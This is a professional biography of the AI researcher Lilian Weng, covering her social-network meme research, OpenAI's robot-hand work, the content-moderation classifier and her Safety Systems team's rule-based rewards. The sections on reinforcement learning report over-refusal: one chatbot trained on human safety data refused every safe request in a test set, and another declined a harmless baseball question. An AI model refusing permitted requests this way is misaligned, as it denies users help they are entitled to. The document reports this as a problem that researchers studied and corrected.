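# Lilian Weng: a professional biography

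## Peking University, Indiana University and the study of how memes spread, to 2014

Lilian Weng is an AI researcher who built and led the Safety Systems team at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and writes Lil'Log, a blog of long technical surveys. She joined OpenAI's robotics team in early 2018, began working on the safety of the company's deployed models in 2023, and left in November 2024. She then co-founded another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. Constantin (2026) reported in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* that she returned to OpenAI in July 2026 to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems that then do the same.

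According to the Chinese technology news outlet 36Kr, Weng entered Peking University in 2005 and studied information management. She then did a doctorate in informatics at Indiana University Bloomington, where she worked at the Center for Complex Networks and Systems Research (CNetS). The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Lilian Weng* entry dates her PhD to 2014 and names Filippo Menczer, a professor of informatics and computer science, as her adviser. CNetS's *Congratulations to Dr. Lilian Weng!* lists Alessandro Flammini, Yong-Yeol Ahn and Steve Myers as the rest of her committee. Menczer, Flammini and Ahn were also her co-authors on the papers that made up much of her doctoral research.

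Her dissertation, *Information diffusion on online social networks*, had three parts. The first dealt with the people who share information and the limits of their attention, and the second with the topics of what they share. The third examined how the pattern of links between people affects what spreads, and how what spreads changes the links. All three bear on why a handful of social media posts reach millions of people while nearly all the others disappear, which is not necessarily because the successful posts are better.

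### Competition for limited attention

In *Competition among memes in a world with limited attention* (2012), Weng, Flammini and colleagues tested whether that conclusion is necessary. They used "meme" to mean a unit of information that passes from person to person, and treated each Twitter hashtag as one. Their data covered 120 million retweets, 12.5 million users and 1.3 million hashtags, according to Indiana University's press release, *Whether tweets live or die depends more on network, competition for attention* (2012).

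They compared these data with an agent-based model, a simulation in which each agent stands for one user and follows a few fixed rules. Weng later explained in a set of slides, *Learning Human Dynamics with Big Data from Online Social Networks*, that every agent has two lists: a screen, which holds posts received from its neighbors in the network, and a memory, which holds posts it has sent. An agent can introduce a new meme or pass on an existing one, and whatever it posts goes to its neighbors' screens. The memory lets agents develop interests, so that they don't just repeat whatever came in last.

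Both lists are finite. Each post drops off a list after a set time, which is how the model represents limited attention. A meme disappears if nobody passes it on before its last copies expire. The team used Twitter data on how often users post something new, how much they retweet and how varied their interests are.

No meme in the simulation was funnier, truer or more useful than any other, but a few went viral and most did not. The distributions of meme popularity and lifetime were consistent with what the team saw on Twitter. This is roughly because luck compounds. A hashtag that happens to reach several well-connected users early has more chances to spread before it expires, and every repost creates more such chances, at the expense of other posts competing for the same attention.

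The model's results no longer fit the data when the team removed either the structure of the social network or the limit on attention. They could also make competition stronger or weaker by changing how long posts stayed on the agents' lists, since a shorter window makes attention scarcer. The model did not need a factor for quality. Weng said in the release that "there is no need to assume different intrinsic values among ideas" to explain why their popularity varies so much.

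Researchers usually modeled the spread of information with methods borrowed from epidemiology, and Weng pointed out that they had always followed one "infection" at a time. In this model, by contrast, new memes keep arriving and have to displace old ones. Flammini compared the system to an ecosystem in which posts are the individual animals, memes are the species, and collective attention is a habitat that can support only so many of them.

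The paper shows that popularity can become very unequal without differences in quality. It does not show that such differences are absent, or that content has no effect on how a particular hashtag fares. The headline of the university's release, which ranks the network and competition above the message, goes further than the model can support, although the text beneath it says the scientists had not concluded that the message plays no role. Other work from Weng's doctorate suggests that content matters somewhat. *Information Diffusion on Online Social Networks*, a summary of her project by the CNetS lab, reports that hashtags whose early adopters had diverse interests were more likely to go viral later. Individual users who kept to a narrow range of topics, by contrast, gained more influence. A later study of Reddit, *Dank or not?*, examined the content of memes directly and noted that few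 others had done so.

### Predicting which hashtags go viral

If popularity depends so much on the network, the network might show early signs of it. In *Virality Prediction and Community Structure in Social Networks* (2013), Weng, Menczer and Ahn looked for those signs in network communities, which are groups of people with many links to one another and few to everyone else. Weng and Ahn designed the study, Weng collected the data and made the measurements, and all three contributed to the analysis.

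The study relies on a distinction between simple and complex contagion. In a simple contagion, such as an infectious disease, one contact can be enough to spread it, and earlier contacts don't make the next one more likely to transmit it. In a complex contagion, each additional exposure significantly raises the chance that a person will adopt an idea or behavior, an effect researchers call social reinforcement. This helps ideas spread within a tight community, where people hear the same thing from several friends, but hampers their spread between communities. Homophily, the tendency of similar people to link to one another, has much the same effect, because members of a community are likely to share tastes. For instance, a meme in Arabic will mostly stay among people who read Arabic.

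The researchers collected a 10% sample of public tweets from March 24 to April 25, 2012. It contained about 122 million English-language tweets with hashtags, from 14.6 million users. They built a network from 595,460 randomly chosen users, linking two people only if each followed the other. They then divided the network into communities using Infomap, an established algorithm. Links inside communities carried more messages than links between them.

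For each new hashtag, they then measured how concentrated its first 50 tweets were. One of their measures was entropy, which is low when most of the tweets come from one community and higher when they are spread evenly over many. If community *i* produces a share *p*ᵢ of the tweets, the entropy in bits is *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. If all 50 tweets come from one community, the entropy is 0 bits. If 40 come from one community and 10 from another, it is about 0.7 bits. If five communities produce 10 tweets each, it is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

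An entropy figure is hard to interpret on its own, because even a hashtag that users picked up at random would collect more tweets in large communities than in small ones. Weng and colleagues therefore simulated four baselines.

| Baseline | What it includes | How the hashtag spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Nothing about the network | The simulation draws tweets or users at random |
| Simple cascade | Network links | A random neighbor of a random adopter adopts the hashtag |
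| Social reinforcement | Network links and repeated exposure | The user with the most adopting neighbors goes next |
| Homophily | Network links and shared tastes | Only neighbors in the same community can adopt |

In the simple cascade, each step continues from an existing adopter with probability 0.85 and otherwise restarts from a new random user. The reinforcement and homophily baselines modify this procedure. Because the real data were a 10% sample, the researchers generated ten times as many tweets in each simulation as the data contained, then sampled a tenth of them.

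Most hashtags never became popular, and these looked like complex contagions: their tweets were about as concentrated within communities as in the reinforcement and homophily baselines, or more so. The early tweets of viral hashtags, however, were spread across communities about as widely as in the simple cascade, as if community boundaries hardly impeded them. The researchers also counted how many times adopters had been exposed to a hashtag before using it, and found that viral hashtags needed as few exposures as the simple cascade did.

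The finding describes how a hashtag spreads across a network but leaves open why any given user picked it up. Friends who use the same hashtag may have influenced one another, or they may just like the same things, and observational data make it difficult to tell which. Weng and colleagues did not try to separate the two effects. They counted both as complex contagion and studied the trapping that the two produce together.

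A hashtag's early spread may still be enough to predict whether it will go viral. The researchers trained a random forest, a machine learning method that combines the votes of many decision trees (500 in this case), to identify future viral hashtags from their first 50 tweets. Two of its inputs, the number of early adopters and the number of their neighbors who had not yet used the hashtag, did not involve communities. The others were the number of communities the hashtag had reached, its entropy measured by tweets and by users, and the share of interactions that stayed within a community. None of the inputs described the subject of the hashtag or the tweets.

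The hardest version of the task was to find roughly the top 10% of hashtags by number of users. Random guessing should be right about one time in ten, and the paper's chart shows 9%. Of the hashtags the full method predicted would go viral, 62% did, about seven times the rate for random guessing. Without the community inputs, the rate was 17%. The full method also found 42% of all the hashtags that went viral, compared with 13% without the community inputs.

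At those rates, if 90 of 1,000 hashtags will go viral, the full method would flag about 61 hashtags, about 38 correctly and 23 wrongly. It would miss the other 52 viral hashtags, more than half. Ninety random guesses would find about eight, so the method is a large improvement from a small amount of data. When the researchers ranked hashtags by tweets instead of users, precision was similar, at 66%, and the method found 36% of the viral ones.

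Two hashtags illustrate the difference the method detects. #ThoughtsDuringSchool had already appeared in many communities by its 30th tweet and went on to spread widely, while #ProperBand stayed concentrated in a few and ended at 65 tweets.

These findings come from about a month of data from one platform. In her slides, which she presented after leaving Indiana for a job at Dropbox, Weng noted that most studies in the field use samples that may be unrepresentative, and that most look at a single system or a snapshot of one. The 2013 paper's results held up with a second way of detecting communities and with networks built from retweets and mentions, but these checks don't show whether the results would hold on another platform.

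In a follow-up paper, *Predicting Successful Memes using Network and Community Structure* (2014), Weng, Menczer and Ahn compared how well three groups of features predicted a meme's success: the influence of its early adopters, its concentration in communities, and the timing of its adoption. The community features were the most powerful predictors. Early popularity was a poor predictor.

### How messages change the network

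Both lines of work treated the network as fixed, but real networks change. Weng, Ratkiewicz and colleagues (2013), in *The Role of Information Diffusion in the Evolution of Social Networks*, therefore examined how people choose whom to follow, using nearly a year of complete records from Yahoo! Meme, a service similar to Twitter. By the end of that period, the service had 128,199 connected users and about 3.5 million links. Of the new links, 84.8% closed a triangle, meaning that a user followed someone whom one of their contacts already followed. Some 21.5% went to a person two steps back along the path by which a message had reached the user, and 19.5% went to the message's original author. These groups overlap heavily because most messages don't travel far. Still, users were more likely to follow people whose posts they had seen often, which the shape of the network alone cannot explain.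 This tendency was strongest among users who already followed more than about 75 others. The resulting shortcuts also carried more messages than ordinary triangle links.

### Later work on the 2012 model

The 2012 model ran only as a simulation, so it could reproduce a skewed distribution but not give a formula for it. The mathematician James Gleeson and co-workers supplied one in *Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity* (2013) by simplifying the model. *Temporal profiles of avalanches on networks* describes their version, in which each user's screen holds a single meme and any new arrival overwrites it. At each step, the model picks one user at random. With a small probability μ, that user invents a new meme, and otherwise the user retweets the meme on their screen. Either way, the meme goes to all of the user's followers.

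Because the number of screens is fixed, one meme can gain a screen only if another loses it. Because no meme is better than any other, each copy produces, on average, about one more copy. Physicists call such a process critical. If the average were below one, memes would die out quickly, and if it were above one, some would grow without limit. At exactly one, most memes die out early while a few become enormous. New memes take some of the screens, so the average approaches exactly one only as μ approaches zero.

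According to *The origin of the criticality in meme popularity distribution on complex networks*, the probability that a meme reaches popularity *n* falls off as *n*^(−3/2) if the number of followers per user does not vary too widely. A tenfold increase in popularity therefore makes a meme about 32 times rarer. This decline is slow enough that some memes can become huge hits without being better than others. The result considerably strengthens the 2012 argument, which relied on a match between a simulation and a dataset, by explaining why the pattern occurs.

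However, a one-meme screen was not enough when Gleeson's group tried to fit data on how popularity changes over time. *Effects of Network Structure, Competition and Memory Time on Social Spreading Phenomena* presents their fuller model, which gives users a longer memory, as Weng's model had done from the start. The fuller model still shows the critical behavior.

In 2017 Qiu and colleagues, including Menczer and Flammini but not Weng, published a model in which agents can judge the quality of memes, with some noise, and prefer the better ones. They concluded that when attention is limited, low-quality information is just as likely to go viral as high-quality information. They retracted the paper in 2019 after finding errors in the analysis, and the corrected results did not support that conclusion. The model itself remains usable, because *Analytical study of quality-biased competition dynamics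 for memes in social media* (2018) had already derived explicit formulas for its behavior directly from its rules. The retraction also does not affect Weng's 2012 result, which came from a model where memes have no quality to judge.

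## Data science, a robot hand and a content filter, 2014 to 2022

After her doctorate, Weng worked in industry for a few years before moving into AI research. According to The Org, a website of career listings, she was a software engineer and data scientist at the file-storage company Dropbox and a staff machine learning engineer at the consumer lender Affirm. The site gives no dates for either job. She kept up her interest in networks at Dropbox, where she prepared a talk that included a slide on the company's own collaboration network.

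Weng started Lil'Log in 2017 as a set of study notes, and she still introduces it that way on its home page. In an interview for OpenAI's *The power of continuous learning* (2022), she said she had not entered deep learning especially early and still considered herself a "newbie." She was first amazed that a researcher could train a model to learn an algorithm instead of designing one by hand. She was soon reading more papers than she could keep track of, so she began writing them up. She also believed the best way to learn something was to be able to teach it clearly. She had not expected the blog to become popular with other researchers.

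An anonymous online profile says Weng joined OpenAI in 2017, while The Org gives February 2018. The later date fits her own account better. She told OpenAI that she spent her first two and a half years there on the robotics team, which the company closed in October 2020. Counting back from the closure gives a start in spring 2018.

### Teaching a robot hand in simulation

The robotics team had been trying since May 2017 to get a human-like robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, according to OpenAI's 2019 blog post announcing the result, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand*. A simulated hand could do it within two months, but the physical hand took more than two years longer.

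*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) described an intermediate step, in which the hand turned a block in its palm to match a target orientation. Weng was one of the paper's 16 authors. The hand had five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom. It had been on sale since 2005, but few people used it because it was so hard to control.

The team controlled the hand with reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by trial and error to raise a numerical score called the reward. The model, called a policy, was a neural network that took in the positions of the fingertips and the block and set a movement for each joint about 12 times a second. If *d*ₜ is the angle between the block's orientation and the target at step *t*, the reward for that step is *d*ₜ − *d*ₜ₊₁, which is positive when the block gets closer to the target. Reaching the target added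 5 points, and dropping the block subtracted 20. The policy was trained without human demonstrations, but it still learned several grasps that people use.

RL needs far more practice than a fragile robot can provide, so all the training took place in simulation. A cluster of 384 machines generated about two years of simulated experience per hour. But a simulator gets many details wrong. For instance, this one applied force directly to the joints, while the real hand pulls on tendons. A policy that relies on such details will fail on the physical hand.

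The team's remedy was domain randomization, which means varying the physics and appearance of the simulation. In each training episode, the block's size could differ from its standard value by up to 5%, its mass by up to 50%, and friction by up to 30%. The researchers also added sensor noise, delays and small random pushes. A policy that works in thousands of slightly wrong simulations has a better chance of working in the real world, which is in effect one more variation.

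To measure this, the researchers counted how many targets in a row the real hand reached before it dropped the block, took longer than 80 seconds or reached 50. Over 10 trials per policy, the median was 13 with all the randomizations, 2 when only the physics randomizations were removed, and 0 with none. Using all the randomizations increased the simulated experience needed for training from three years to about 100. The resulting policy still performed better in simulation, where its median was 50, than on the real hand, where its 10 trials ranged from 1 to 50.

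The policy also performed better because it could remember earlier steps. Versions without memory reached medians of only 3 to 3.5. After five seconds of simulated handling, the researchers could tell from the network's memory, with 80% accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. The policy had apparently learned to assess the object it was holding and adjust to it.

### Automatic domain randomization

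In the 2018 work, people had to choose the range for each property manually. If a range is too narrow, the policy fails on the real robot, and if it is too wide, the policy struggles to learn. Manually chosen ranges also go out of date. When the team retested its 2018 policy a year later, after modifying the hand, the median fell from 13 to 2.

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, introduced automatic domain randomization (ADR), which widens each range as the policy improves. Take the size of the cube. Training starts with a single size, 57 mm across, so the upper and lower limits of the range are both 57 mm. ADR then works as follows:

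1. It sets the cube to exactly one of the limits, say the upper one, and draws every other property at random from its current range.
2. It runs the policy and counts how many goals the policy reaches in the episode.
3. After 240 such results, it takes the average. If the average is 20 or more, the upper limit rises by one step. If it is 10 or less, the limit falls by one step. Otherwise, the limit stays where it is.

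The lower limit works the same way in the other direction. The simulated size is 57 × e^(0.15λ) mm, and ADR adjusts λ in steps of 0.02, so the first step raises the upper limit to only about 57.2 mm. By the end of training, the range ran from 49 to 66 mm, about 15% either way, or roughly 50 net steps in each direction. This was three times as wide as the range the team had chosen for the block in 2018. ADR did this for dozens of properties at once, including friction and gravity.

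For the block task, the team trained one policy with ADR and another with hand-chosen ranges for the same length of time. On the physical hand, the ADR policy averaged 13.3 targets in a row and the other averaged 2.7. A longer ADR run raised the average to 32. Policies that faced wide ranges from the beginning learned more slowly than those that started with narrow ones.

### How well the hand solved the cube

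Existing software, not the policy, worked out which faces to turn, using Kociemba's algorithm. The hand carried out the moves with two actions, flipping the whole cube to bring a different face to the top and rotating the top face by a quarter turn. Training ran for several months and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

The researchers tested the hand on one random scramble that takes 26 face rotations and 17 flips, or 43 actions. Only about three positions of a Rubik's Cube require as many as 26 quarter turns, so this is close to a worst case. The hand started each trial with a solved cube and had to scramble it, which is as hard as solving it and easier to set up. The team also counted how often the hand completed at least 22 actions, which it treated as equivalent to solving a cube that needs 15 rotations. Each policy again had 10 trials.

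| Training | How the system tracked the faces | Mean actions completed | Easier scramble | Hardest scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, several months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| ADR, several months | Cameras only | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

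With samples this small, two successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. One of the failures on the hardest scramble, though, came after 42 of the 43 actions.

The team also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together and poked the cube with a plush giraffe. The hand could still perform several flips and rotations in each test, but the researchers did not measure how much worse it did.

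Weng worked mainly on vision. She was one of five people who developed the vision system and one of three who applied ADR to it. She also contributed software for the robot and helped write the paper. The paper's statement of contributions does not support the anonymous profile's claim that she led the project. It names Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, as the team's leader, and lists him and five others, but not Weng, as leading aspects of the project.

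The vision system estimated the cube's position, orientation and face angles from three cameras, and it too learned only from simulated images. Randomization cut its orientation error on real images from 129 degrees to 7.8, while the error in simulation rose from about 4 degrees to 6.5. The face angles were harder to estimate because the fingers and palm hid much of the cube, so most of the experiments used a cube with built-in sensors to measure them.

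### The dispute over the announcement

Critics objected to how OpenAI had presented the result. Design News' *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the company's blog post "misleading", chiefly because the hand had not learned to solve the puzzle. DeepLearning.AI's *Cube Controversy* summarized the complaints that Kociemba's algorithm was more than a decade old and involved no learning, and that the cube contained sensors that tracked its segments. *Gary Marcus: Four Steps Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a passage in which Marcus later described the system as a hybrid of a symbolic algorithm and deep RL.

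OpenAI argued that choosing the moves had never been the point. A footnote to the post explains that the team focused on what was still difficult for machines, "perception and dexterous manipulation". The paper notes that software can easily compute a solution and that the key problem is sensing and control.

This answers the first complaint well, at least as far as the research goes, though a headline about "solving" the cube could easily mislead a casual reader. The complaint about sensors is more serious. The post gives success rates of 60% and 20% and lists the sensor cube among its prototypes, but does not mention that those rates came from it. With cameras alone, the success rates were 20% and zero.

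OpenAI gave up on robotics in 2020 because other fields had far more data to learn from, according to remarks by Zaremba quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*. OpenAI began to rebuild a robotics team in 2024.

### Applied AI Research and the content filter

At the start of 2021, Weng began leading OpenAI's Applied AI Research team, which worked on putting large language models to practical use. She told OpenAI that she was proudest of the team's safety projects. These included a set of tests for how readily a model produces hateful, sexual or violent text, and a classifier that sorts text into categories to detect such content.

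*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov et al., 2022) explained how the team built the classifier. Weng, Todor Markov and Chong Zhang are listed as equal contributors. The classifier could check both what users typed and what a model wrote back, and OpenAI offered it to developers through its Moderation endpoint.

The team first defined five categories of undesired content: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. It singled out three severe kinds for separate detection: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. The definitions also covered what the classifier should let through, such as sex education or hate speech quoted in order to comment on it. Context remains a problem because "I will kill you" counts as violence under these rules, even though it may be harmless in a novel.

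To keep the labels consistent, the researchers held regular sessions with the labelers to go over borderline cases and rewrote the instructions as they went. They found that accuracy was a poor way to check the work. If one text in 1,000 involves self-harm, a labeler who marks everything as safe is 99.9% accurate but misses every case. For each category, the auditors instead reviewed 10 texts that labelers had marked as undesired, to catch false alarms, and 10 that the classifier had scored as likely to be undesired, to catch misses.

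The worst content was also rare, which made training harder. In one sample of users' prompts, about one in 2,500 involved self-harm and about one in 5,900 contained hateful threats. Labeling texts at random would have wasted nearly all of the effort. The team used active learning, in which the current classifier's scores help determine what people label next. The team still chose some texts at random, so that the data would resemble real use. It chose others because the classifier scored them as likely violations, or because their scores were near 0.5, where the classification was least certain.

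In an experiment with three rounds of about 2,000 texts each, around 40% of the texts that active learning picked were undesired in some way, compared with 3.4% of those picked at random. For self-harm, the shares were 1.85% and 0.09%, or 37 and about two useful examples in a batch of 2,000.

When real examples were scarce, the team used the language model GPT-3 to write artificial ones. The team also filled in templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people or an object, to teach the classifier that neither a harsh adjective nor the name of a group is hateful by itself. An earlier version of the classifier had labeled the phrase "black women" as hateful.

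### How well the filter worked

The researchers scored the classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that belong to a category, and recall is the share of texts in the category that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1, while random guessing scores about the category's share of the data.

By this measure, labeled text from OpenAI's customers, used with their consent, improved the classifier most. A classifier trained only on public data scored 0.063 for self-harm on real traffic. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised this to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labeled samples of real traffic raised it to 0.621. A more sophisticated technique, which trains the model to represent public text and customer traffic in similar ways, raised the score from 0.063 to 0.281 when the team had no labeled traffic, but only from 0.621 to 0.632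 when it did.

The team also compared its classifier with Perspective API, a tool for detecting toxic comments from Google's Jigsaw unit.

| Test data | Category | Perspective API | OpenAI's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test set | Hate | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| OpenAI's test set | Violence | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| TweetEval, a set of tweets | Hate | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Posts from the forum Stormfront | Hate | 0.88 | 0.91 |
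| Jigsaw's comments | Hate against a group | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Jigsaw's comments | Insults | 0.88 | 0.85 |

OpenAI's classifier did best, as expected, on data that OpenAI had labeled by its own definitions. Its lead was small on the tweets and forum posts, which are better evidence because it had not trained on either set. Perspective API beat it in four of the five categories of Jigsaw's data, although OpenAI had trained it on some of Jigsaw's other comments. Markov and colleagues concluded that a classifier's definitions need to match how people will use it.

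The team acknowledged several weaknesses in the classifier. It could still give a text a higher score for hate because it contained the word "gay", or a higher score for sexual content because it contained "her". Unusual spacing and spelling could cause it to misclassify text. Only about 5% of the training data was in a language other than English, and the team had not rigorously tested how the classifier performed on such text. The definitions reflected an American context. The team also warned that when labelers disagree, going with the majority can silence the minorities whom hate speech targets.

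These figures describe a system from 2022. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced a new moderation model, built on GPT-4o, that checks images as well as text.

### Social bias and the turn to safety

Weng also worked on social bias in DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. She told OpenAI that the model would produce only women when users asked for a nurse, and only white people when they asked for a professor. It had picked up these patterns from its training data or from real-world statistics. She and the team designed one process to reduce the bias and another to measure whether that worked, with people judging the results. She gave no figures for how much it helped, and called it "just a start".

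In the same December 2022 interview, she said she believed the field was on the right track toward artificial general intelligence, by which she meant AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. But she said making models bigger was "not the only recipe", and "the most urgent challenges right now are alignment and safety." Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people want. Weng thought alignment and safety might to some extent be the same problem, that of controlling or steering a model. If people can't convey their goals to a very powerful system, they will get less value from it, and the system will lack guidance on what to avoid.

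## Building OpenAI's Safety Systems team, 2023 to 2024

Weng set up a team to work on the safety of the models OpenAI offers to the public after the company released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Growthyweb's *OpenAI Faces Another Departure in Its Safety Leadership* (2024). That page is not a careful source, since it also credits her with leading the Rubik's Cube project, but the timing fits other changes OpenAI made that year. Dave Willner, the head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023. Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) reported that OpenAI stopped looking for a replacement and instead set up three teams: Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness.

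Safety Systems worked on deployed models. For example, the team had to decide how ChatGPT should respond to requests for malware and train it to respond that way. Superalignment, led by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, looked for ways to control future AI smarter than humans. Preparedness assessed whether models could contribute to catastrophes. Its framework covered cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to the newsletter Obsolete. The boundaries between the teams were not strict, because OpenAI's description of Safety Systems also included the safe deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

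In May 2024, OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Weng sat on it as head of Safety Systems, alongside four directors and several other senior employees. She became vice president of research and safety in August, and in September the board turned the committee into a permanent body of outside directors. By November, Safety Systems had more than 80 members, according to News Minimalist's *OpenAI safety researcher Lilian Weng announces departure after seven years*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report.

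### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Much of the team's work concerned when and how a chatbot should refuse a request. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes one of the team's methods. Tong Mu and Alec Helyar are listed as equal contributors, and Weng is the last of the 10 authors, a position that often goes to the senior researcher.

The method modifies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots. First, the developer trains a language model on examples of good answers. People then compare or rate several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments as a numerical score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot so its answers score higher. The reward model replaces human judges, who could not grade every answer the chatbot produces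 during training.

This works only as well as the judgments behind it. In one of the team's experiments, some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not help users in other countries. The first chatbot that the team trained on human safety data refused every safe request in the test set, because the data contained three times as many examples that favored a refusal as examples that penalized one. This happened even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The team fixed the problem by adding examples that marked refusals of safe requests as bad answers.

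### From written rules to a reward

Mu and colleagues wanted to put detailed instructions into the reward without first turning them into thousands of human ratings. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an earlier method, also used a language model to give feedback, but it relied on general principles such as choosing the less harmful response. Such principles leave the model a lot of discretion over what counts as harmful.

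The team's rules first set the right type of response. A request for criminal advice should get a hard refusal, meaning a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Someone who expresses a wish to harm themselves should get a soft refusal, which acknowledges their feelings and encourages them to seek help. A request to summarize a news article about a crime should get a normal answer.

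The researchers then broke these rules into 21 propositions, simple statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language." A separate language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each relevant proposition is true. Language models are more accurate at such narrow questions than at applying a long policy all at once. The grader still has to be capable, since the largest one agreed with human labels 94% of the time on average and the smallest only 44%.

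The grader's probabilities also determine how likely the answer is to fall into each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed. The total reward for an answer *c* to a prompt *p* is

*R*(*p*, *c*) = *R*ₕ(*p*, *c*) + Σ *w*ᵢ φᵢ(*p*, *c*)

where *R*ₕ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, φᵢ is one of the probabilities, and *w*ᵢ is its weight. To find the weights, the team had a language model write four answers of varying quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. It then fitted the weights so that better answers would beat worse ones by at least one point. Each pair that falls short adds max(0, 1 + *R*(worse) − *R*(better)) to the total error. The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

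One of the paper's test prompts is a request for instructions on creating a bomb. The table below shows how the reward would rank three possible answers. The helpfulness scores are invented for illustration, while the rule-based scores are hand-set class weights that the team tried.

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Rule-based score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a bomb | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
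| Refusal with a lecture | 1.5 | −0.33 | 1.17 |
| Short apology and refusal | 1.2 | +1.0 | 2.2 |

Ranked by helpfulness alone, the instructions would come first and the short refusal last. The rules reverse that order, but the lecture scores only 0.17 points higher than the instructions, so this pair adds an error of 0.83. Fitting the weights would reduce the error, for instance by increasing the penalty for disallowed content.

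In the experiment, the model trained only for helpfulness refused the request and added several sentences about its role and people's safety, which the researchers classified as a judgmental refusal. The model trained with rules replied, "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request."

### How well the rules worked

The team compared three chatbots of about GPT-4's size. The first was trained only for helpfulness, the second also on human safety data with the imbalance corrected, and the third with the rule-based reward. Researchers on the team judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They classified 283 of the prompts as safe to answer and 70 as requiring a hard refusal.

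| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety feedback | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages, *a* and *b*, as 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is low if either is low. The model trained with human feedback was very safe but often refused harmless requests. For example, it refused to give the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, while the rule-based model answered the question.

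The rule-based model's 1.3-point lead over the helpfulness-only model is too small to be conclusive given the margins of error. The difference was much clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. By the team's own measure, 96% of the rule-based model's answers were safe, compared with 69% for the helpfulness-only model.

The human-feedback model was still safer. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, judged 1.2% of its WildChat answers unsafe, compared with 4.8% for the rule-based model. The F1 score gives equal weight to needless refusals and dangerous answers, which may be reasonable for mildly offensive text but is much less so for instructions that could get people killed. The rule-based model's higher F1 score, the paper's headline result at 97.1 against 91.7, therefore shows that it balanced safety and usefulness better, not that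 it was safer.

The method also needs far less human labor. The team labeled only 518 answers by hand to check and improve the grader's instructions. The human-feedback approach did worse on both safety and needless refusals when limited to the same number of answers. Changing a rule is also faster than collecting new ratings. The rules did not noticeably reduce performance on four general capability tests.

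Mu and colleagues cautioned that the method works better for behavior that is easy to specify, such as whether an answer contains an apology, than for qualities such as how good an essay is. It also replaces some human supervision with a language model's judgment, which could amplify that model's biases. The automated safety tests used many of the same propositions as the training, so the human evaluation and Llama Guard provide a more independent check.

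### A conversation with ChatGPT

Weng made her most criticized public remark in September 2023, when OpenAI was introducing voice conversations in ChatGPT. She wrote on X that she had had an emotional conversation with the chatbot about stress and work-life balance, and had felt heard. She said she had never tried therapy but this was probably it. Critics objected that a comforting chat is not the same as therapy, which is hard work meant to improve a person's mental health.

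She was describing her own experience, not offering evidence that chatbots can treat anyone. Still, the comparison was careless for someone responsible for the product's safety. Her team's rules were more cautious the following year. Under them, an ideal response to a user considering self-harm had to encourage the user to seek professional help.

### Hallucination

Weng wrote on Lil'Log about problems close to her team's work. In an October 2023 post on attacks that make models produce unsafe output, she mentioned how much effort her team had put into making safe behavior the default. In a February 2024 post on training data, she stressed that collecting good human labels takes careful work, which people in the field tend to value less than work on models.

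Her July 2024 post, *Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs*, dealt with models that make things up. She thought people had come to use "hallucination" for almost any mistake, so she limited it to fabricated output. An in-context hallucination conflicts with material the model has been given, such as a document it is summarizing. An extrinsic hallucination has no basis in the model's training data, which Weng treated as a stand-in for world knowledge. She argued that to avoid extrinsic hallucinations, a model needs to be factual and to say when it doesn't know something.

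Some of the causes of hallucination that Weng discussed lie in the training data, which contains errors and goes out of date. Later training can cause problems too. She described experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, who found that models learned new facts slowly during fine-tuning and hallucinated more once they had learned them. This suggests that fine-tuning is a risky way to update what a model knows. She also cited evidence that RLHF makes a model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether it is right.

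One of the detection methods she covered checks whether a paper cited by a model exists by asking the model several times who wrote it, rather than asking directly whether the paper is real. The answers are less likely to agree if the paper is invented.

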